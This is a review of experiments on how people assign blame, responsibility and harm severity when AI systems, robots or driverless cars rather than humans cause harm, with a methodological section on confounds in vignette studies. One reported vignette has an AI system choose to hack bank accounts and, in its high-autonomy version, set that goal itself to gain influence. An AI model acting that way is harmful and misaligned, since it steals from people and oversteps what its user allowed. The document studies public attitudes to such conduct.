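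People may also draw finer distinctions when judging the human's role than when judging the machine's. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports experiments in which 780 people read about a hospital patient who died after an AI triage system wrongly gave them low priority. A nurse either had to approve each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no role once the system was running. Participants rated the AI system's responsibility about the same in all three versions, but their ratings of the nurse differed greatly between the last version and the other two (*d* above 1.39). Ratings of the hospital's IT staff and board also changed. It made little difference whether the nurse had to approve decisions or could only intervene, although regulators treat that distinction as important.

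The AI system's rating didn't change, which is a little surprising because the machines in Awad and colleagues' study got less blame when a human shared the driving. One possible reason is that the hospital story always includes humans to blame. Without the nurse, there are still the IT staff and the board, whereas a car with two machine drivers has no human driver.

### A user who gives instructions

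With newer AI systems, the human may give an instruction and leave the system to carry it out. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado report experiments using a scenario in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. With low autonomy, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. With medium autonomy, the user only tells it to make money, and the system chooses hacking. With high autonomy, the system also sets the goal, because it has decided that money would give it more influence. Participants, a little over 50 in each group, gave these average ratings out of 100.

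| Autonomy of the AI system | Causality (AI / user) | Foreseeability (AI / user) | Blame (AI / user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 / 82 | 52 / 81 | 47 / 87 |
| Medium | 80 / 51 | 69 / 42 | 74 / 50 |
| High | 78 / 48 | 69 / 41 | 73 / 49 |

All three stories end with the same crime, yet blame on the AI system rises from 47 to 74 when it chooses the method. Letting it choose the goal as well makes no further difference. The foreseeability column is odd, because a system that breaks into a bank on request is as able to foresee the losses as one that thinks of the idea itself. Participants may have inferred what the system could foresee from how much they blamed it.

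Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants blamed humans more for the same part in the crime:

- An agent who hacked the accounts on instruction averaged 87 if human and 47 if an AI system.
- An agent who told the other to hack the accounts averaged 87 if human and 57 if an AI system.
- An agent told only to make money, who then chose hacking, averaged 94 if human and 74 if an AI system.

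The researchers recruited the readers of the swapped stories separately, and those readers were about seven years older on average, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The gaps are large enough that age probably doesn't explain them. A human can refuse an order more easily than most people think an AI system can, which would justify at least some of the difference.

In another version, the AI system's developer had either skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer a major cause and blamed the user less, but their ratings of the AI system hardly changed. Describing the AI system as two parts, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, also reduced the user's blame. With medium autonomy, it fell from 50 to 28, even though the user had given the same harmless instruction. The number of parties named in a story can evidently change the blame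 a good deal, regardless of what anyone did.

### Who else people can blame

Blame for "the machine" is hard to compare across studies because researchers have often asked about different parties. Awad and colleagues asked some participants about the car and others about the company that made it, then combined the answers under the label "Industry". Chu and colleagues asked about the automated system and its manufacturer together in one question about blame. Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver.

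Stojilović and colleagues asked participants about the car and the company separately. By the end of the experiment, participants blamed the self-driving car and the taxi driver equally, but they gave the company behind the self-driving car an average blame rating of 68.4, compared with 34.8 for the taxi driver's company. If the researchers had asked only about the car and the driver, they would have found no difference in blame between humans and machines.

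Participants even blamed the victim slightly more when a machine was involved (26.3 versus 20.9). Separate ratings don't have to add up to 100, so people can blame everyone more. But courts have to divide a fixed total, and they can't assign any of it to an AI system because it is not a legal person.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where a generative AI system had a part in an accident, such as deleting a business's data or leaking a manuscript. Each person judged two cases and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Of those who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one. Whether people blamed the system was only weakly related to how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems they used in daily life.

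The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the company and the user. For the leaked manuscript, three participants had all first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One gave the AI system's whole share to the company, raising the company's share to 55%. Another divided it roughly in proportion to the existing shares, which gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user, so the company had less fault than before and the victim had far more.

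If the company should take over all of its system's fault, then some of that fault wrongly went to the user, the victim or both in 71 of the 97 cases where people had blamed the AI system (73%). If sharing the fault in proportion is also acceptable, the figure falls to 26 of 95 cases (27%). Sharing a party's fault in proportion means multiplying everyone else's percentage by 100 / (100 − *a*), where *a* is the share to be removed. With *a* = 15, the victim's 10% becomes 11.8%, which is well below the third participant's 25%.

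Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list, so we don't know how much people's answers would have changed anyway. The study does show that a low share of the fault for the company, or a high share for the user, can depend on whether the form lists the machine. Most of the mock jurors who moved fault in this way had not learned anything new about what the user or victim did.

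### Whether blame spills into severity

If blaming someone more for an injury made people rate it as worse, all these differences in blame would affect severity ratings too. Liu and Du's crash experiment looks like an example, since people assigned more blame and gave a higher severity rating when the automation caused the crash. But as Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff point out, the text described the automation's failure as a "malfunction" and the driver's as "inattentiveness". A malfunction may suggest a car out of control and a harder impact, which could raise both ratings without either affecting the other.

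A correlation between blame and severity wouldn't settle the question either, because worse outcomes also increase blame. None of the experiments described above reports such a correlation for the same raters. The closest evidence is from experiments where the same people rated both how wrong an act was and how responsible each agent was for it.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a wartime pilot who bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. A general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory. The pilot was either a human or an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants rated the bombing about equally wrong in both cases (*p* = 0.21). They held the AI pilot much less morally responsible than the human one, with *d* ranging from 0.62 in the United States to 1.22 in Germany,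 and they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI (*d* between 0.58 and 0.73). The average responsibility of pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the two cases.

Killing soldiers who have surrendered may be so obviously wrong that the wrongness ratings had no room to differ. Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser story is less open to this objection, because its wrongness ratings varied widely depending on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. The type of agent again affected blame but had no overall effect on wrongness. Wrongness is not the same as severity, but if blame affected all of people's other judgements about an event, it should have affected their wrongness ratings too.

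Kneer and Christen's result also suggests that spillover is most likely when there is no human nearby to blame. If the wish to blame someone makes a loss seem larger, as Ames and Fiske think, people who read about the AI pilot have no more reason to exaggerate the deaths than people who read about the human pilot, because they can blame the general. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian on an empty road, they have nobody nearby to blame. That would fit the crash stories, in which people blame the machine more and also rate the harm as more severe, but testing it would take an experiment that varies who else is at fault and asks only about the injury.

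## Objections to machines making moral decisions at all

People can object to a machine making a decision without minding what it decides. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) opens with a statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which opposes letting machines decide on the use of violent force at all. That objection would apply even if the machine's aim were perfect. If ordinary people feel the same way about machines acting as surgeons or lifeguards, they may rate a machine's action as more harmful simply because a machine decided on it. People object strongly when researchers ask who should make such decisions, but much less consistently when asked about a particular decision.

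### Who should decide

In most of Bigman and Gray's studies, people in the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine decision-maker. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the decision-maker was appropriate for making "these decisions", should be the one to make them, and should be forbidden from making them. Bigman and Gray combined these ratings into a permissibility score.

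In the surgery story, a car has hit a child and damaged his spinal cord. An operation could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the drone story, a colonel or a computer fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
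| Life-and-death driving decisions | Not stated | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | Not stated | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Surgery | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Drone strike | Four children die, the terrorist survives | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Surgery | The child recovers fully | 2.71 | 3.43 |

These are large gaps, with Cohen's *d* between 0.62 and 1.61, compared with 0.42 for negative feeling in Chu and colleagues' crash data.

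The gap narrowed only from 0.90 to 0.72 points when Jason recovered, and part of that narrowing may be due to wording, since only the first surgery story described HealthComp as lacking compassion. In a larger drone study with randomly assigned outcomes, the missile either killed four children and missed the terrorist, or killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few bystanders. The better outcome raised permissibility ratings for both the colonel and the computer, and the gap between them did not change significantly.

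However, the three statements were about "these decisions" in general, so someone could be glad that Jason recovered and still expect HealthComp to lose more patients than doctors do. In a later study, Bigman and Gray therefore stated a success rate of 75% or 95% for either HealthComp or the doctor. HealthComp still scored lower (2.49 against 2.94). This could mean that participants objected to the machine regardless of its results, but they may also have paid little attention to the percentages, since the higher success rate made no significant difference for the doctor either.

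When participants had to choose between the doctor and the machine, HealthComp, success rates affected their choice. With equal success rates, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. About two-thirds of people therefore seem to prefer a doctor to an equally successful machine, but would choose the machine if its success rate were 20 percentage points higher. The other 28% still chose the doctor. Probably no more than that would refuse the machine whatever its results, since some of them may have doubted the figures or wanted a bigger improvement.

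People were also more willing to let the machine advise than decide. Of 100 people who chose a decision-maker for Jason's operation, 4 picked HealthComp, 32 picked Dr. Jones alone and 64 picked Dr. Jones with a recommendation from HealthComp.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion partly to people seeing less of a mind in machines than in humans. Participants rated the parole computer somewhat below the human committee on agency (2.73 against 3.88 out of 5) and far below it on experience (1.20 against 3.70). When the researchers controlled for both ratings, the gap in how permissible participants found decisions by machines and by humans disappeared in the stories of the failed surgery and the failed drone strike, and shrank by 60% for parole. In the story of the successful surgery, only agency explained a significant part of the gap.

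A weakness of these analyses is that nobody randomly assigned how much of a mind participants perceived. Two further experiments varied the description of the mind. Participants rated a colonel as a more permissible decision-maker when he was described as having more agency (3.27 against 2.71) or more experience (3.24 against 2.76), so perceived mind can matter, at least for humans. But giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it describe its own emotions did not make it a significantly more permissible decision-maker (2.43 against 2.29). This was a weak test, because participants rated even the emotional version only 1.95 out of 5 for experience. Bigman and Gray also suspect that an emotional computer unnerves people, which would cancel out any benefit.

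### Which decision the machine makes

The Finnish-led study *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In most of them, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will most likely never wake up. A human or robot doctor either turns off his life support or keeps it on, and participants rate their moral approval of the decision, rather than of the doctor, from 1 to 7.

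In the first experiment, with 628 English speakers, approval for turning off a patient's life support was 0.76 points lower when a robot did it than when a human did. Approval for keeping it on did not differ significantly. A Czech version showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points for turning it off. Laakasuo and colleagues argue that if people objected to machines making such decisions, they would approve less of both, because in both cases a robot decides whether the patient lives.

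That is evidence against explaining approval ratings by a general objection to machines making moral decisions, but it doesn't contradict Bigman and Gray. Someone can think a robot shouldn't decide a patient's fate and still approve of its decision to keep him alive. The approval studies are probably the better guide to harm severity ratings, because a question about harm, like one about approval, concerns a particular action. The large gaps in permissibility may therefore be weak evidence of how people rate harm.

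In three of the experiments, one agent recommended what to do and another made the decision. Approval for turning off life support was highest when both were human and lowest when both were machines. It was lower when an AI recommended and a human decided than when both were human, so having a human make the decision did not remove the gap. When the decision was to keep life support on, approval did not depend on who recommended or decided. People may dislike a machine's part in ending someone's life but welcome a second opinion on an operation that could cure a child, which would explain the seeming conflict between these results and the popularity of Dr. Jones plus HealthComp.

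The patient's own wishes may matter too. In the fourth experiment, a conscious, terminally ill patient who was suffocating repeatedly asked to die. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that the gap disappears when such a patient asks the doctor to withdraw treatment, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference was 0.29 points in the human's favour, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.70, so the true gap could easily be as large as in the Czech study. In the other three versions, including one where the doctor gave a fatal dose of sedatives, people approved significantly less of the robot. The original analysis also found no significant evidence that the gap depended on the kind of treatment.

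Competence had a clearer effect. When the text described both doctors as precise and admired by their colleagues, approval for turning off life support no longer differed significantly between them (the gap was 0.15 points). But a gap of 0.47 points appeared for keeping it on, again in the human's favour. One explanation that Laakasuo and colleagues consider is that people want a decision-maker they doubt to keep the patient alive, because someone can still correct that mistake. This would explain why people are more willing to let the robot turn off life support when it is described as competent, but not why they then mind it keeping the patient alive.

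The last experiment involved only AI doctors and tested whether explanations help. Approval was 0.21 points higher when the AI used a method it could explain, and rose with the AI's past accuracy. An extra 12 percentage points of accuracy made up for the lack of an explanation. Both effects were small, and because the experiment had no human doctor for comparison, it can't show how much of the gap between humans and machines they account for. The whole series is exploratory, since none of the group's hypotheses held up consistently.

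### Rescuing the wrong person

The same group had earlier found a selective effect in a rescue story. In *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023), two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat and everyone falls into cold water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the pair. Rescuing the pair saves more lives but leaves an innocent man to drown.

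In the first experiment, 216 Finns rated the robot's rescue of the fisherman about one point more acceptable, on a seven-point scale, than its rescue of the motorboaters. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and not significant. Later experiments separated the effect of guilt from that of the number of people saved by making the fisherman drunk instead, or by making everyone equally guilty or innocent. English-speaking participants found it 0.69 points less acceptable for an android than for a human to save a drunken fisherman and let two innocent people drown. When everyone was equally guilty or innocent, saving one person instead of two was 0.49 points less acceptable for the android than for the human, but saving the two was about equally acceptable for both.

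Across the experiments, the average approval gap between robot and human lifeguards was −0.29 when the lifeguard rescued the guilty party, on a scale similar to Cohen's *d*. It was −0.06 when the lifeguard rescued the innocent party, which is not significantly different from zero. If people minded robots choosing who lives, both choices should have produced a clear gap. However, the robot also lost some approval for rescuing two people instead of one (−0.12).

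Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people judge a robot more harshly than a human when it breaks the most obvious moral rule in the situation. That explanation fits the lifeguard results but not the doctor results. Participants generally approved more of turning off the comatose man's life support than of keeping it on, yet turning it off was the decision they judged more harshly when a robot made it. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that no existing theory predicts which decisions will produce a gap between judgments of robots and humans.

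In some cases people prefer the machine's decision. Sundvall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people judged a robot nurse more harshly than a human nurse for forcibly medicating a patient, but judged the robot as favourably as the human, or more so, for respecting the patient's refusal. They also describe a 2019 study by Malle and colleagues in which a human pilot or an AI was ordered to launch a missile that might kill bystanders. People blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying. A general objection to machines making moral decisions should make people dislike an AI that refuses an order, because it is making a moral decision on its own.

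### Acting and standing by

Most research on this question uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In 2015, Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a human more for sacrificing one person than for doing nothing, but this was not true of a robot. Accounts of the robot result differ. Sundvall and colleagues write that people blamed the robot equally for both choices, while three of the original researchers and a new co-author write in a follow-up that people blamed it more for doing nothing.

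That follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016), uses the runaway mine train that Chen and Xie later adopted, with pictures of a human, a human-looking robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI at the controls. In the first experiment, with 633 participants, the human received more blame on average for diverting the train (47.9 out of 100) than for leaving it alone (27.8). The mechanical robot received less for diverting it (24.0) than for leaving it alone (31.4). These figures are for a version that mentioned the switch without emphasising the man on the side rail. When the text emphasised him, the difference between human and robot disappeared.

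People blamed the robot about half as much as the human for choosing to kill a miner, which is hard to reconcile with a general objection to machines making such choices. Some of this leniency came from people who refused to blame a machine at all. Across the experiment, 35.5% of those who read about an artificial agent rejected it as a target of blame in their written explanations, and many of them set the blame scale to zero. But the reversal remained after the researchers excluded people who had rejected the robot.

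The result needs some caution. A second experiment with 941 participants didn't reproduce it. In a third, people who read the story without pictures blamed the robot equally for acting and not acting (26.4 for both) and the human much more for acting (53.0 against 22.3). Malle and Scheutz give a p-value of 0.031 for this difference between robot and human, which matches a one-sided test; the usual two-sided value would be about 0.06. With pictures, the p-value was 0.08. Two other studies support the original result, however. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed robots more for failing to intervene. In *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, participants rated it as more permissible for artificial agents to sacrifice one person than to do nothing.

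A machine's appearance also affects how people judge it, but not consistently. In Malle and Scheutz's first and third experiments, people judged the human-looking robot much as they judged the human, and judged only the mechanical robot differently. In one of Sundvall and colleagues' experiments, the android lost approval for rescuing the drunken pair, while a simple floating drone did not.

In 2023, another team, also led by a researcher named Zhang, found a gap in the opposite direction from Malle's. Participants rated a decision in the trolley dilemma, a version of the runaway-train problem, as less moral when an AI made it than when a human did (53.1 against 61.7), though not as more wrong. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes the team's third experiment, which added the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the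 trolley is to push someone into its path. In that experiment, morality and wrongness ratings did not depend on whether the agent was an AI or a human. But participants considered the AI's action less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's in the trolley case, while judging the two alike in the footbridge case.

People judged acting more harshly in the footbridge dilemma than in the trolley dilemma, but the extra criticism of machines was no larger in the footbridge case. This suggests that machines don't attract the most extra criticism for their worst decisions. Perhaps pushing someone to their death seems so bad that people hardly care whether a human or a machine does it.

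### How an objection could raise a harm rating

Almost none of these studies reports harm ratings separately, so the link from objection to severity has to be argued for. One possibility is that people count being decided about by a machine as part of the harm. The argument would run as follows:

1. It is bad for a patient if a machine decides whether he lives, because nobody who can feel for him has considered his case.
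2. This is bad for him in addition to any injury, and even if the machine decides correctly.
3. When someone asks how harmful the action was, raters count everything bad that it did to him.
4. They therefore give a higher harm rating when a machine decides, even if the injury is the same.

A rater who reasons this way is making a moral judgment that the patient has really suffered an extra harm, and isn't confused.

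The other possibility is that disapproval spreads from one question to the next:

1. A rater disapproves of the machine's decision, or of a machine deciding at all.
2. The questionnaire offers several scales, and the rater uses all of them to express disapproval.
3. The harm rating therefore rises, although the rater doesn't think the victim is any worse off.

These accounts make different predictions. If being decided about by a machine is itself a harm, harm ratings should be higher for a machine than for a human, by about as much when the patient recovers as when he dies. This gap should mostly disappear when the machine only advises, because a human then decides. If raters' disapproval is instead raising their harm ratings, a good outcome should remove the gap only for raters who object to the particular decision, not for those who object to any machine deciding. Advice from a machine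 should still raise harm ratings if raters disapprove of its involvement, and the gap should also appear on other scales, such as wrongness and blame.

Hidalgo and colleagues' tsunami story tests the first account most directly, because participants did rate harm. The account predicts a gap even when the algorithm chose the certain plan, but the harm ratings for that plan were about equal. Defenders of the account could reply that thousands of deaths make any further harm seem trivial, but a gap did appear after the failed evacuation, an even greater disaster.

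The rescue studies also count against the first account, though less directly. In three of the experiments, Sundvall and colleagues asked how harmful the lifeguard's decision was, along with questions about wrongness, acceptability, permissibility, blame, punishment and praise. Averaging all seven answers gave essentially the same results as wrongness and acceptability alone, and the robot was rated worse mainly for particular choices. The average could hide a different pattern in the harm answers. The seven answers were closely related, which would be expected if disapproval spreads, but also if people sincerely thought that leaving the wrong person to drown was both more wrong and more harmful.

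In the life-support experiments, an AI's recommendation lowered approval even when a human made the decision. If people rate harm as more severe when they approve less of the decision, harm ratings should rise in that case too, which would fit the second account better than the first. But participants rated approval, and nobody has shown that their view of the harm changed with it.

The second account also has a problem, because people don't rate machines more harshly on every scale. In Malle and Scheutz's three experiments, the type of agent affected blame in two but had no clear effect on whether people called the decision wrong. In the trolley experiment that PsyPost describes, ratings of permissibility and blame differed between AI and human, but ratings of morality and wrongness did not. The account fits even less well with the people who set a robot's blame to zero. They rejected the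 machine as a moral agent, and this made their ratings more lenient.

Bigman and Gray came close to testing whether the objection affects severity. In their stories about the failed surgery and the drone strikes, they also asked how much compensation the victims' families deserved. They had planned a separate paper on the answers, but dropped it because the effects were less clear than they had hoped. This doesn't rule out a difference, but the participants' clear objection to the machine making the decision did not clearly change how much they thought the families should receive.

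## When a difference between agents counts as a confound

Suppose people rate a pedestrian's broken leg 5.4 out of 7 when a driverless car causes it and 5.0 when a human driver does. Whether the gap of 0.4 is an error depends on how it came about and what the ratings are for. A researcher studying attitudes to technology would want to keep the gap, while someone who wants to know how bad a broken leg is would usually want to remove it.

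### Four explanations of one gap

Changing the agent may change the severity rating through a mediator, a factor that the agent affects and that in turn affects the rating. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of diet, which depends partly on a person's income and education and in turn affects the heart. Perceived intent is a mediator if people think an algorithm intends less harm than a recruiter does and therefore rate the harm as less severe.

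A confounder is a common cause of two things that distorts the apparent effect of one on the other. Age raises the risk of both Alzheimer's disease and death, so a comparison of death rates that ignores age will overstate the disease's effect. In a vignette experiment, nothing can confound the effect of agent type, because the researcher assigns it at random. But agent type can confound the effect of the injury. Suppose the machines in a collection of stories mostly break bones while the humans mostly hurt feelings, and people rate the same harm as more severe when a machine causes it. Comparing the ratings will then overstate how much worse people consider broken bones than hurt feelings.

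A measurement artefact makes ratings differ between groups that hold the same opinion. One group may rate the harm to the leg 5.4 and another 5.0, even though both consider it equally severe.

The last possibility is a morally relevant difference, a feature of the case that gives people a good reason to judge the harm greater or smaller. Such a difference can also be a mediator. For example, the type of agent may affect perceived intent, which in turn affects the rating, and perceived intent may also be a good reason for the rating to change. Schuler and colleagues warn that statistics generally can't establish what causal role a variable plays, so researchers have to argue for it from what they know of the subject. Whether the variable *ought* to affect the rating is a further, moral question.

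Replacing a driver with a driverless car can change the rating by at least five routes:

- Raters imagine a different event, such as a harder impact, and therefore a worse injury.
- They expect different consequences, such as the same fault injuring other people.
- They see a different relation between agent and victim, such as contempt or its absence, and count that as part of the harm.
- They blame or disapprove of the agent more or less, and the harm rating moves with the blame.
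- They read the scale differently, because "very harmful" means one thing for a car and another for a driver.

The difference between the two average ratings is only the sum of all five effects. Those effects can cancel out, so a difference of zero doesn't prove that the ratings are free of confounds.

### An argument that the ratings are distorted

The case for treating the gap as an error is short:

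1. The two versions of the story contain identical injuries.
2. How severe an injury is depends only on what happened to the victim.
3. People rate the injury differently when the agent changes.
4. The ratings therefore reflect something other than severity.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and they are all plausible. A surgeon, for example, can set a broken leg without knowing who was driving. But each premise is open to a serious objection that an experiment would help to test.

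### What raters fill in for themselves

The two versions may contain the same words about the injury and still leave raters with different pictures of it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a survey information equivalent if changing one detail leaves people's beliefs about the background unchanged. In symbols,

*B<sub>i</sub>*(*Z* = 1) = *B<sub>i</sub>*(*Z* = 0) for every participant *i*

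where *Z* is the version and *B<sub>i</sub>* is what participant *i* believes about the rest of the scenario. In the crash story, *Z* would be 1 for the driverless car and 0 for the driver, and *B<sub>i</sub>* would include how fast the car was going and how long the pedestrian spent in hospital.

Dafoe and colleagues had 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and varied whether the text called it a democracy. When the text gave little other information, the word "democracy" changed participants' beliefs about every background feature the study asked about. They thought the democracy was richer, more likely to be mostly white and Christian, and more likely to be an American ally. These inferences were reasonable, because the features tend to go together with democracy. Similarly, a reader who learns that a driverless car hit somebody may reasonably infer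 that it happened on a city street, that the car didn't brake and that a wealthy company will pay.

There is some evidence that descriptions of AI systems have similar side effects. In an experiment in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), about 250 participants read that an AI called Corion either was or wasn't autonomous. Those told it was autonomous also thought it much more sentient (*d* = 1.30) and saw somewhat more harm from AI (*d* = 0.28), although the manipulation concerned only its autonomy. In the first experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants thought an AI system that hacked bank accounts was far better able to foresee the result than the user who had only asked it to make money (67.9 against 38.1). This is weaker evidence because the system and the user also did different things.

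A scenario with a machine can also include more people who might be blamed. Zhai found in *Not in Control, but Liable* that people hold the users of driverless cars responsible for accidents because they expect the users to foresee what might happen, not because they think the users have more control. People may therefore blame a passenger in a driverless taxi when they would not blame a passenger in an ordinary one.

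The obvious remedy is to state the details that raters would otherwise guess, such as the speed, the accident record, the exact injury and who pays. Rachlinski and Wistrich stated most of these in their study of damages. Dafoe and colleagues found that stating details helped mainly with those details and closely related ones. When the text described a country's trade and alliances, beliefs about those features differed less between the versions, but beliefs about its religion, wealth and oil still differed a good deal. Asking participants to think about the situation in general, rather than about a particular country, made no real difference.

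Raters may also not believe what they read. The taxi studies by Liu and colleagues stated the same safety record for both kinds of driver, but students still trusted the self-driving car's performance about one point less on a ten-point scale (5.37 against 6.38 in China, and 5.14 against 6.19 in South Korea). Zhang and colleagues at Cardiff gave the human and the machine the same impeccable record, and people still blamed them differently. Stating an accident rate can even worsen the confound, because readers who expect driverless cars to be very safe may conclude that one with an ordinary human's record is defective. Dafoe and colleagues describe a similar risk in their own study, where setting the scenario in the Middle East would make "democracy" even more informative about a country's religion.

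Their preferred remedy is to give the detail an accidental cause. In one version of their text, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president survives and the country remains a democracy, or the president dies and the army takes over. Since the bullet's aim is unrelated to the country's religion or wealth, readers have less reason to change their beliefs about those things. The differences shrank for most background features.

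A crash study could do the same with a taxi company that owns both driverless and human-driven cars and sends out whichever is nearest. Readers would then have no reason to think that the driverless cars were on busier streets or met more careless pedestrians. Some differences would remain, because a driverless car has its own sensors, software and way of braking, and researchers can't randomly assign the car without also assigning these. They would have to decide which of these differences are part of being a machine and which to hold fixed. For a severity rating, they should at least hold the force of the impact fixed.

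Researchers can check for leftover differences by asking raters about things the agent could not have affected. Dafoe and colleagues asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, which its present government could not have affected. A crash study could ask where the pedestrian was standing before the car appeared, how busy the road was and what the weather was like. If the answers differ between versions, raters are picturing different events.

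The main result may still hold despite such a difference. In the nuclear-weapons study, people were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the experiment, and the version with the shooting gave a slightly larger effect than the others. But researchers can't know this without checking. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments in political science and found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of them.

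### One fault in every copy

Some of what people infer about machines is true and important. For example, a software fault can affect a whole fleet of cars, whereas a driver's moment of inattention doesn't spread to other drivers. If a fault led each affected car to injure a pedestrian once in 10,000 years on average, nobody would notice it in a single car, but it would injure five people a year in a fleet of 50,000.

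People seem to generalise more readily from machines than from humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) describes 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with over 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. A mistake by an AI system lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans.

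Manoli and colleagues tested whether this also happens with wrongdoing. Participants read about an office assistant who either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely that assistant and others of the same kind were to do various immoral things. In the first study, with 720 people, reading about one bad chatbot raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93, and reading about one bad human raised the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly.

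In the second study, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants rated AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misdeed raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but barely changed the rating of humans when Ezal was human (4.05 to 4.15).

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, which seems too strong. After the misdeed, participants still thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general. They had also known many humans but few AI systems, so they should learn more about AI from one more case. The first study supports this reading, since it found no clear asymmetry when the human group was as narrow as the AI group.

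A rater who thinks of the whole fleet has a reasonable concern, but whether it belongs in the harm rating depends on how the rating will be used. A regulator deciding whether to recall the cars should consider future victims. A severity weight for a broken leg should not include them, because a system that multiplies the weight by the expected number of broken legs would then count them twice. To find out whether raters are including them, researchers could add to both versions that nobody else was ever at risk, because the company found and corrected the fault the same day or because the driver never drove again. If the gap in ratings disappears, it came from raters counting imagined future victims.

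The higher safety standard for machines raises a similar problem. Liu and colleagues had found that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, so in a further experiment they had 120 young South Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. Participants accepted the risk of the trip about as much as an earlier group had for a human-driven taxi (4.61 against 4.62) and trusted the car's driving about as much (6.02 against 6.12), but their negative feeling was still much higher (5.36 against 3.51). The comparison isn't fully randomised, because the researchers reused the human-driver group from the previous study, but it suggests that a better safety record can remove one difference between agents and leave another.

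The exact multiple is less certain than the direction. The death rate that half of the Chinese participants called acceptable for human-driven traffic was about a ninetieth of China's actual rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers.

People can want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers without rating the injuries they cause as worse. But if raters judge an injury as more severe because the car fell short of a safety standard, their ratings reflect that standard as well as the injury. Researchers could test for this without including a human driver. They could describe the same broken leg caused by a driverless car that is either as safe as a human driver or five times as safe, and ask only how severe the injury is. The injury is the same in both cases, so any difference in the ratings must come from something else.

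### Whether being wronged is part of the harm

The premise that severity depends only on what happened to the victim can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading covers pain, weeks in hospital and lost wages, and the broad reading adds how somebody treated her.

Suppose a hiring manager rejects a woman because he despises women. A defender of the broad reading can argue that being treated with contempt is bad for her in itself, in addition to the loss of the job, and that an algorithm has no contempt to show. If so, the manager has harmed her more than the algorithm would have, even if the job and salary are the same, and raters who give him a higher harm score are responding to a real difference in harm. Gray and Wegner's finding that electric shocks hurt more when somebody chose them on purpose gives this argument some support, although the study was small.

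The step from "the algorithm has no contempt" to "she suffers no contempt" is weak. If the people who built the algorithm didn't care whether it was fair to women, she may have good reason to feel insulted by them. She may also find it degrading to have a machine sort her application at all. If so, the extra harm would be in the machine case.

Another objection is that the contempt belongs in the wrongness rating. Someone who accepts this can agree that the manager behaved worse and still hold that the woman lost exactly as much. If a designer adds together separate penalties for harm and disrespect, and the harm ratings already include disrespect, the system will count disrespect twice. But a system that measures only harm may ignore something that matters a great deal to victims if its ratings leave disrespect out.

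The broad reading also fits only some of the results. It can explain why people rate some human discrimination as more harmful, but neither a driver nor a driverless car shows contempt for a pedestrian by swerving away from a falling tree. To explain the higher ratings for the car, a defender of the broad reading would have to say that an injury is worse when it is caused by something that can't apologise or answer for it. That claim may be defensible, but it needs a separate argument.

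Experimenters can separate the two readings by asking some questions only about the victim's condition (how much pain she is in, how long she will take to recover, what she can no longer do) and others about how badly she was treated. If changing the agent changes only the answers about treatment, a single question such as "how harmful was the action?" mixes the two readings.

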